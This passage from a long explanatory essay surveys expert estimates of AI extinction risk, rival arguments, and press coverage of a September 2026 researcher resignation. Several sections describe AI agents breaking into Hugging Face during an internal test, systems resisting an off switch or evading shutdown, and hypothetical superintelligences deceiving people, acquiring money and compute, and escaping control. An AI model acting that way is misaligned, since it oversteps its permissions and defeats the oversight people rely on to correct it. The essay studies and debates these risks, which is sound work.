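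Another 2026 study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They judged that 18 of these had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, though a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as a challenge to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation titled a companion article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Among respondents, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits, according to Tech Brew (2025). But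 the survey dates from summer 2024, and an open question about people's greatest worry cannot show how likely they think extinction is, since someone who gives it a 5% chance might well answer "disinformation".

The often-quoted 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. In one version of the question, 1,321 people estimated how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

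### Why the estimates are hard to interpret

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly affect the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the four versions of its question got similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. The version with the 10% median asked only about disasters that happen because people cannot control AI. Its median should not have been higher, since such disasters are a subset of all those that AI might cause. Each researcher answered only one of the three versions that asked directly about extinction, so nobody had to reconcile the two figures. Still, the result suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

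The effect can be much larger. In work connected with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median public estimate of the danger fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed the question's examples and its format, from percentages to odds.

The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate among the audience at a Harvard University event was between 40% and 60%, though the organisers had adapted their question from the one with a median of 5%. People who attend an event about extinction risk are unusually likely to worry about it. Critics think the surveys of researchers have a milder form of this problem. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*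 reports complaints that its questions were slanted towards alarm.

Public figures' estimates cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, another winner of the Turing Award, at under 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. They are not all estimating the same thing. The list gives the safety researcher Paul Christiano 46%, but that number comes from a 2023 post in which he estimated the chance that humanity would in some way irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

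An estimate may also include the effect of the warning. If someone expects governments to respond to the danger, their estimate should be lower than if they expect no response. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore give different estimates.

Even experts who use the same definitions disagree, partly because the argument has four steps and moderate differences of opinion at each step compound into a large difference in the final estimate. If someone gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of extinction is about 6%. At 80% a step it is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%.

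In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found two clusters of opinion among 111 AI experts. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think people could simply turn it off. The other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

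Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least worried knew least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to.

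More discussion does not necessarily bring the sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work together to find out why. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether even the most informative of these events had happened would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

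These numbers are all summaries of people's judgement, whereas an insurer's estimate of house fires comes from a record of past cases. They are good evidence that many informed people do not consider extinction far-fetched, but poor evidence for any particular figure.

### Drives, goals and off switches

LeCun gives the most direct reply to the argument about resistance. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, and gave social animals a concern with rank. AI did not evolve, so they expect it to have neither unless somebody builds them in. LeCun has since argued that developers can give AI systems objectives that include guardrails the systems cannot ignore.

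He is right that a clever machine need not resemble an ambitious human, and this weakens many of the frightening comparisons between AI and conquerors. But the system in the off-switch example had no urge to dominate. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but has no human-like intentions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to fit that description, and they were still harmful.

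LeCun's guardrails would work by giving a system a strong enough reason to leave the switch alone. In the example, that reason would have to outweigh an 18-point increase in the chance of success. The disagreement is therefore over whether developers can reliably engineer such a reason and make it cover every other way of avoiding correction. The 2026 incidents suggest that they cannot yet do so. They may learn how, and LeCun would then have been right that the danger was avoidable.

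### Would warning signs be enough?

Another reason given for not fearing extinction is that, although a superintelligence might be hostile, people would see the danger coming. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They wrote that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve us. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate everything from mining to building data centres, and governments could step in at any stage. It could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but people would first have to build such weapons and hand them over.

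The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he considered AI an existential risk, mainly because people could use it maliciously.

Swoboda and colleagues think that opportunities to intervene are much more valuable before superintelligence exists than after. Once it exists, it could earn money on financial markets, deceive people and hide its intentions until resistance was useless. Its dependence on human labour might not give people much control over it, just as the people who grow food for a company's employees do not control the company. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described AI agents that could earn money, buy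 their own computing power and spread across networks. They would still need people to run the power stations, but those people would not need to know that they were serving AI agents.

Richards and colleagues also expected robotics to lag far behind software, which would keep AI dependent on us for a long time. Bengio replies that AI as good as a robotics researcher would speed up robotics as well.

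The events of 2026 partly support the reassurance. The signs appeared while the systems were still too weak to threaten humanity, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work. But in the same Axios report, the US Treasury secretary says "We can't pause" because China would not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died, and others did not.

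The reassurance also depends on people being able to stop AI once they have a good reason, so it is inconsistent with the claim that AI is inevitable.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (one of Lazar's co-authors in 2023) and Sayash Kapoor, offers a more developed alternative to the extinction argument. Their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use the products. The last step is slow. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology especially slowly, so Narayanan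 and Kapoor expect society to have time to adapt.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and people can limit this by auditing it, monitoring it and restricting its access, even if its goals are flawed. They consider estimates of the probability of extinction too speculative to guide policy, and would rather make society resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading.

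They look right about adoption so far. Only about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests has fared less well. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is not necessarily against one's interests, so this finding does not strictly refute the prediction, but it does make the prediction harder to believe.

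Slow adoption is also less reassuring about extinction than about jobs. AI companies adopt AI fastest, using it to write code and do research, and the break-in at Hugging Face began inside one of them. A dangerous system could do harm before customers such as hospitals adopted it. The case for AI as a normal technology therefore depends more on whether monitoring and access controls work than on how fast customers adopt AI. In July 2026 these safeguards at OpenAI failed to contain agents much weaker than a superintelligence.

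Swoboda and colleagues examine a related view, that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, malicious or short-sighted, so society should work on those failings and need not study superintelligence. They reply that if every bad decision about AI counts as a human failing, the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. It also doesn't help if humanity has only one chance to get superintelligence right.

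### Is the fear hype or panic?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". He argues that the companies have exploited old tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. In that myth, AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses. He also says the industry presents technical progress as almost a law of nature. He therefore rejects both the fear of extinction and the claim that AI is inevitable, as Lazar and his co-authors did.

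Ball is right that knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an authority on pandemics, military strategy or how governments behave in a crisis, and whether AI could kill everyone depends on all of these. He also notes that journalists seldom questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

The charge of hype is less convincing as an account of people's motives. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, as Ball himself mentions, and Joy was worried in 2000, long before companies had chatbots to sell. Hinton left Google to speak freely. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt" and that senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

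The staff statement of July 2026 can be read as a sincere warning or as advertising. Its signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down their own industry, which would be an unusual way to promote it. But they included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Even if the warning serves the companies' interests, it could still be true.

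In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the political writer Michael Lind (2026) is more concerned with the laws that fear might produce. He argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He writes that there is no "one" AI, and thinks comprehensive regulation wrongly treats a tool with many separate uses, in medicine, commerce and defence, as a single technology.

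Covid killed millions of people, so the comparison in his title works better as a criticism of a rushed response than as evidence that there was nothing to fear. "Panic" means a reaction out of proportion to the danger, and nobody can judge that without first deciding how large the danger is.

Lind cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and wrote that authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. But the post he quotes also supports new measures alongside existing law. Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly follow harm. They can deter a company from causing a small disaster, but after an extinction there would be nobody to sue or prosecute. Rules for particular uses, such as those in hospitals or banks, would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's internal test.

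### Distraction and regulatory capture

Other critics object to the effects of talking about extinction. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who believe the warnings blindly will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Richards and colleagues, who give the fullest reason, argue that governments pass a limited number of laws and that funding and attention are also limited, so making extinction a global priority must take something away from work on privacy, biased software or surveillance.

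Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction risk a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. The comparison is fair to anyone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but multiplies the chance by an infinite loss, though not to someone who thinks the chance is 5%, since people insure against much less likely events. In 2023 they also suspected that most AI researchers did not really believe in the danger, because those researchers would not want to stop all AI research or have governments control it tightly. Sandle reports a November 2026 survey in which most respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development, which makes this suspicion harder to maintain.

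Bengio answers the charge that talking about extinction risk is a distraction by saying that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change in case it hurts the fight against child labour. But this shows only that people rarely complain about causes competing for attention, not that attention is unlimited.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe,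 but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that one fear simply drives out another in people's minds. It is much weaker evidence about the scarcity that Richards and colleagues describe. A respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for surveillance. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. To test the effect on institutions, researchers would have to compare bills, research budgets and news coverage as attention to extinction risk rose and fell.

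Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence that talk of extinction has not drawn attention away from AI's present harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. These examples show that institutions kept addressing present harms, but not whether they would have done more without the talk of extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, though, works for the Future of Life Institute.

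The regulatory capture objection is about who writes the rules. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* complained that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, said their open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Large companies might also welcome costly safety rules that keep out smaller competitors. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on publishing AI models could make it harder to prevent monopolies or to inspect how the models work.

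Regulatory capture is a danger in any industry with a few rich companies and complicated technology. But the biggest AI companies have not consistently sought strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, although it was aimed at the largest models and would have spared most small competitors. *Nature* also argued that fear of an all-powerful AI weakened the case for regulation by encouraging countries to race. If that is right, companies stand to gain more from having no rules than from writing them. Capture, where it happens, is a reason to keep companies from drafting the rules, whatever the chance of extinction.

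## How the dispute is carried on in the media

Ball complained that journalists seldom asked where claims about extinction came from. The coverage of September 2026 is a good test of his complaint because it began with a few short posts that anyone can compare with the stories.

### From a resignation to the White House

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in a series of seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, rather than on safety. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said Anthropic carried on anyway because its staff understood the stakes but thought that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving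 models' capabilities.

The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). An AI researcher also says in the newsletter Interconnects that Coxon arranged the story in advance, and suspects that he asked safety campaigners to spread his posts. Both writers consider this normal publicity, not a conspiracy. Coxon told CNN that he had first planned just to quit, then decided that his resignation might as well be useful, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026).

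Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported both men's posts by the next morning. Two more Anthropic researchers then backed Coxon, one of whom called his account "broadly accurate".

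By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had been giving similar warnings since 2023. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

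Paddo thinks the difference was that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. Interconnects gives more weight to the fact that "fear sells" and to the summer's events, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, which had made people outside the industry more willing to listen. More than a thousand AI company staff signed the July statement, yet it caused much less alarm. One case can't settle this, but it suggests that support from insiders was not enough by itself. The signers, though, were asking for help with slowing down, while Coxon and Hubinger gave a deadline and a percentage, which are much easier to put in a headline.

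On 9 September Coxon gave interviews to CNN and Axios. The Associated Press asked him, Anthropic and OpenAI for comment, but none replied in time for its report, which Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The report quoted the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, who wanted guarantees of AI safety "before it is too late", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. According to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of the resignation.

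Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years was "not unreasonable". On Thursday 10 September, as Donald Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. He answered, "No, I don't have any", and turned to the race with China. Constantin put both remarks into one story the next day. She took Hinton's from Business Insider, which had taken it from the BBC, and Trump's from Bloomberg and CNBC. Most readers meet such a dispute in stories like this, where a scientist and a president appear to be answering each other. In fact they spoke to different reporters, and Trump said nothing about Hinton's reasons.

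### The executives and the administration reply

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He began with AI that improves itself, including at Anthropic, and the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, both of which worried Coxon. He argued that the industry should slow down to give companies and governments time to find and reduce the dangers. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

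The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo objects that the two agreed only about the danger, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and did not think a private company should make such decisions alone. That is a little harsh, because going slower is a step towards what Coxon wanted. But anyone who saw only the CNN quotation would have missed their main disagreement about who should make these decisions.

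Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on X that people could lose control of the future to AI, and that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. He wrote that avoiding both dangers meant walking "a narrow middle path". In the passages Sunil quotes, Altman mentions losing control but not extinction.

Trump answered the executives on Monday 14 September. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote on Truth Social that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that his administration had already stopped AI companies, and Amodei in particular, from doing bad things. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) summarises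 part of his case as a claim that the industry was already regulated.

JD Vance spoke to reporters the same day, and the fullest account is IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). Vance said that AI obviously had risks as well as benefits, but he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name the companies or say what they hoped to gain. Asked about calls for a pause, he said the administration was concerned but wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China. He acknowledged that every technology carries risks before saying that Americans should not be scared of anything.

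By 20 September political writers were treating Vance's position as election strategy. In Salon, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) described his talk of Frankenstein as a half-sceptical act that other Republicans could copy. When shared on social media, the article carried a blunter headline that told readers not to believe the act. In October Vance also made a comparison with Covid, as Lind did in the title of his article.

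In these remarks, Trump and Vance both assumed that the government could control AI, at least within the United States. Trump boasted of having restrained AI companies, and Vance wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules so that they could "make it stick". Their arguments against slowing down were the race with China and suspicion of the companies. Neither said that nobody can stop AI, so showing that AI is not inevitable would not rebut their arguments.

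The idea that companies cannot stop appeared in the coverage as an explanation of their behaviour. Stanciuc called the situation a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone. This is the race argument applied to companies. It may well describe what people at the companies think, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody can stop AI development, not even a government that could bind every company at once.

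### How the claim changed as it spread

Coxon's best-known sentence was about what other people believe, which is easier to check than a prediction because a reporter can ask them. The National left out the reference to other people's beliefs in its headline for a Bloomberg story, *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). So did the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, in its headline for a report by Kanchwala (2026), *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Other outlets changed who held the belief or how bad the outcome would be.

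| Source | The claim as it appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's third post | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | |
| The National, headline | AI could kill us all | No believers and no date |
| Kanchwala, headline | It could kill us all by the end of the decade | No believers |
| Fortune, text | Some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade | Fewer believers and a vaguer outcome |
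| TMZ, text | Coxon believes that AI could kill us all by the end of the decade without regulation | A different believer and a new condition |
| Sanders, on social media | The people building AI admit that it could threaten the future of humanity | A vaguer outcome and no date |

The Associated Press's change to "some" was accurate, since many people who build AI, including Yann LeCun, think extinction very unlikely. Both headlines put the claim in quotation marks, which shows that someone said it. But a reader would probably assume that Coxon was giving his own forecast rather than describing his colleagues.

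The numbers were also easy to mix up. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, which the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World took to mean 2030 in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covered the next ten years, to 2036. Someone who read the two posts together could wrongly conclude that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, saw a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. Hinton's "not unreasonable" did not necessarily mean that 10% was his own estimate. Lichtenberg describes Hinton's earlier estimate of 10% to 20% as the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range as the odds of human extinction.

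Axios also explains why a percentage sounds different outside the industry. AI researchers call their estimated probability of a catastrophe "p(doom)", and among them 10% can mean that they are very uncertain about something without precedent. Most people hear it as they would an engineer's warning that one in ten of the next generation of aircraft would crash. This difference does not mean the public has misunderstood. Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the risk was that high, and someone who sincerely believes that has as much reason for alarm as a passenger on one of those aircraft.

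Some reports also made mistakes unrelated to probability. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story said Coxon was alarmed by what he had seen in three years at Anthropic. He had spent only four months of that time at Anthropic and the rest at another company, as he told Axios in an interview by Mills (2026), *Scoop*. The Associated Press text mentioned both companies. The same story said his posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts how often it displays a post, and one person can account for several views.

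Coxon narrowed his claims in the days after the resignation. In his CNN interview of 9 September, as paraphrased by TMZ, he said that present AI was not a threat to civilisation but that the speed of its improvement frightened him. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that the companies sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about one another and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

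Coxon had been talking about the future all along, since his original posts said that systems would "soon" be superhuman, so the interview was not a retraction. But it weakens the impression that he had discovered wrongdoing at Anthropic, which Axios created by calling him a "whistleblower" in its headline. A whistleblower usually reveals something hidden, while Coxon was mostly giving his judgement of a danger that his employer had discussed in public for years. He did reveal that executives sounded more frightened in private, but reporters could not easily check this until his colleagues spoke up.

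Coxon's proposal for a temporary ban got much less attention than his warning. The Associated Press did not mention it. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained on 10 September that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do, and that Coxon had failed to address this "most essential question". His sixth post had briefly offered an answer. By leaving out his proposal, reporters helped create the version of his warning most likely to make people feel helpless.

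News outlets also described Vance's remarks differently. In the headline of Sunil's report, Vance "rejects" calls to slow AI development, while IANS wrote that he "questions" the companies' push for regulation and noted that he had not explicitly endorsed a pause. The IANS account is closer to his words. He plainly wasn't enthusiastic about slowing down, but he had said he was concerned and had not ruled anything out.

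### Did the press sensationalise the story?

The harshest critic was the technology writer Karl Bode. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), published on 24 September, he accused the press of telling the public that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everybody. He thought the industry had persuaded journalists of this, and that they had neglected the many ways hasty use of unfinished AI could actually kill people.

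The reports by Stanciuc, the Associated Press and Axios do not fit this description, because none of them said that AI had become conscious and all of them attributed the claims about extinction to named people. Bode's charge is fairer as a criticism of the headlines that dropped the attribution, and of the amount of coverage. A newspaper can mislead people about how likely something is by running it at the top of the page for a week, even if every sentence is accurate.

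Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the related argument that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's power. Some reporters did raise this possibility. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The Associated Press also mentioned the share sale and the sceptics. Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he had left two months before he would have received any of its shares. Mills added, however, that he still owned shares in OpenAI.

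Ball's complaint needs some qualification, because journalists did ask about motives, in some cases within a day. They asked less often about evidence. The Associated Press and Axios stories leave out why Hubinger chose 10% rather than 1% or 50%, and neither quotes a named researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely, such as LeCun. Axios gives the views of Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Elon Musk, Amodei and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, all of whom take the danger seriously.

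Interconnects raises a different concern, that the September coverage pushed people towards the extremes, so that those who reject the extinction warnings will also dismiss lesser dangers. Its author thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but considers attacks on infrastructure and biological disasters well worth debating. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that headlines about catastrophe reduced concern about AI's immediate harms. However, he is worried about people who disbelieve the headlines, and an average over all participants could hide a reaction among that group.

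### What studies of AI news have counted

Researchers use content analysis to study how the media usually treat AI, because a few weeks of coverage by a few outlets cannot show this. They collect a large sample of articles and sort them by subject, tone or framing. Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, and some responses to it, stand out over others. "AI labs race towards superintelligence" and "AI labs gamble with our lives" could both be headlines for the same events, but the first makes losing the race look like the danger.

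The largest recent study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), covers millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. A computer program represented the words as numbers that capture how people use them, then grouped the texts into topics. The researchers read the most typical texts for each topic and discussed the topics with people who work in AI. They held 30 interviews in 2021, before the public became interested in chatbots, and 27 in 2023, after it had.

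Anthis and colleagues found three main debates. One is about method, whether people design an AI system's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as developers add computing power. Another is about mind, whether AI is a passive tool or something more like a person. The third is about morality, above all whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The argument between Amodei and Trump in September 2026 therefore followed a pattern that existed by 2024. The researchers also suggest that a nuanced position is hard to promote because people struggling to keep up with a fast-moving subject fall back on frames they already know. They designed the study to discover frames, not to test hypotheses, and they interviewed professionals, so it is better evidence of which frames exist than of how the public uses them.

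Fabrizio Gilardi, whose experiment with Hoes tested the effect of such headlines, has worked on the coverage itself. With another group of colleagues, he measured the amount and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives, which Anthis and colleagues list:

- existential risk, in which AI threatens humanity's survival;
- effective accelerationism, in which people should develop AI as fast as possible;
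- immediate societal risks, such as bias and disinformation;
- balanced risks, in which both present and future dangers deserve attention.

The list is useful for sorting opinions about danger, but it has no category for inevitability. Someone could hold any of the four views and also think nobody can stop AI. Inevitability is not a main theme of the three debates in the study by Anthis and colleagues either, so counting articles in these categories would not show how often the press presents AI as unstoppable.

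Searching for the word "inevitable" would not work well either. It would miss Vance's Paris speech, in which he spoke of "the AI future", and it would wrongly count the Interconnects post, which says it was inevitable that more people would start to take AI safety seriously. Writers usually take the arrival of AI for granted through small choices of wording, such as "when AI replaces doctors" instead of "if". People would have to code such sentences by hand, and they would often disagree.

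Fears of losing control are easier to trace. In a study that predates chatbots like ChatGPT, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied 671 headlines that British outlets published between January and May 2023, and found impending danger to be a prominent theme. That theme covers many dangers other than extinction, such as lost jobs and students cheating. A headline count is also a poor guide to what the articles contain, as the Associated Press story on Coxon shows.

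The best-known figures on who gets quoted come from a Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, which examined 760 articles from six British outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government. Industry sources were then mostly promoting products. In September 2026 they were also warning about AI, so a reporter could get both the hopeful and the fearful view without calling anyone outside the industry.

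### The Munk Debate and false balance

A staged debate gives both sides the same amount of time. On 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debates in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while the share that disagreed rose from 33% to 36%. The organisers award victory to the side that gains support, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

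Both "sceptics win AI debate" and "most of audience sees AI as an existential threat" would have been accurate headlines. Readers could have learned little about public opinion from either, since people who buy tickets to such a debate are not typical of the public.

The shift of three points is weak evidence that the sceptics argued better, because a side that begins with more supporters has more of them to lose. If one person in ten on each side changed their mind for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments, the majority would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, leaving it at 63.6%, which rounds to the actual result. To separate persuasion from this effect, the organisers would have to publish how many people moved in each direction and compare those numbers with the numbers for a similar group that had not heard the debate.

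The motion was also vague. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% might vote for it because even a small chance of everyone dying is a threat, while someone who put it at 5% might vote against it because extinction was still unlikely.

Critics of such formats worry about false balance, giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. The usual example is climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about 53% of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that warming was entirely natural. Scientists at the time overwhelmingly agreed that humans were contributing.

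The charge of false balance is harder to make about extinction from AI, because experts are divided. Giving LeCun as much time as Bengio does not misrepresent a consensus. But a debate between one side that says the threat is real and another that says it is not leaves out the views in between. The median researcher in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, gave an estimate of 5%, which fits neither side.

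In September 2026 the Associated Press and Axios failed at balance by quoting no sceptical scientists, rather than by giving them too much space. The contrary views came from Trump and Vance, who talked about China and the companies' motives. Because the only researchers quoted were afraid, readers could reasonably have concluded that everyone who understood AI was afraid. Quotes from LeCun or Narayanan would have shown them that some experts reject the fear, and given them reasons to weigh against Hubinger's.

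## What the public believes and what changes its mind

Within a month of Coxon's resignation, four organisations published national polls of Americans about AI. Most people were worried about it and wanted companies to slow down, but far fewer wanted them to stop.

### The polls of September 2026

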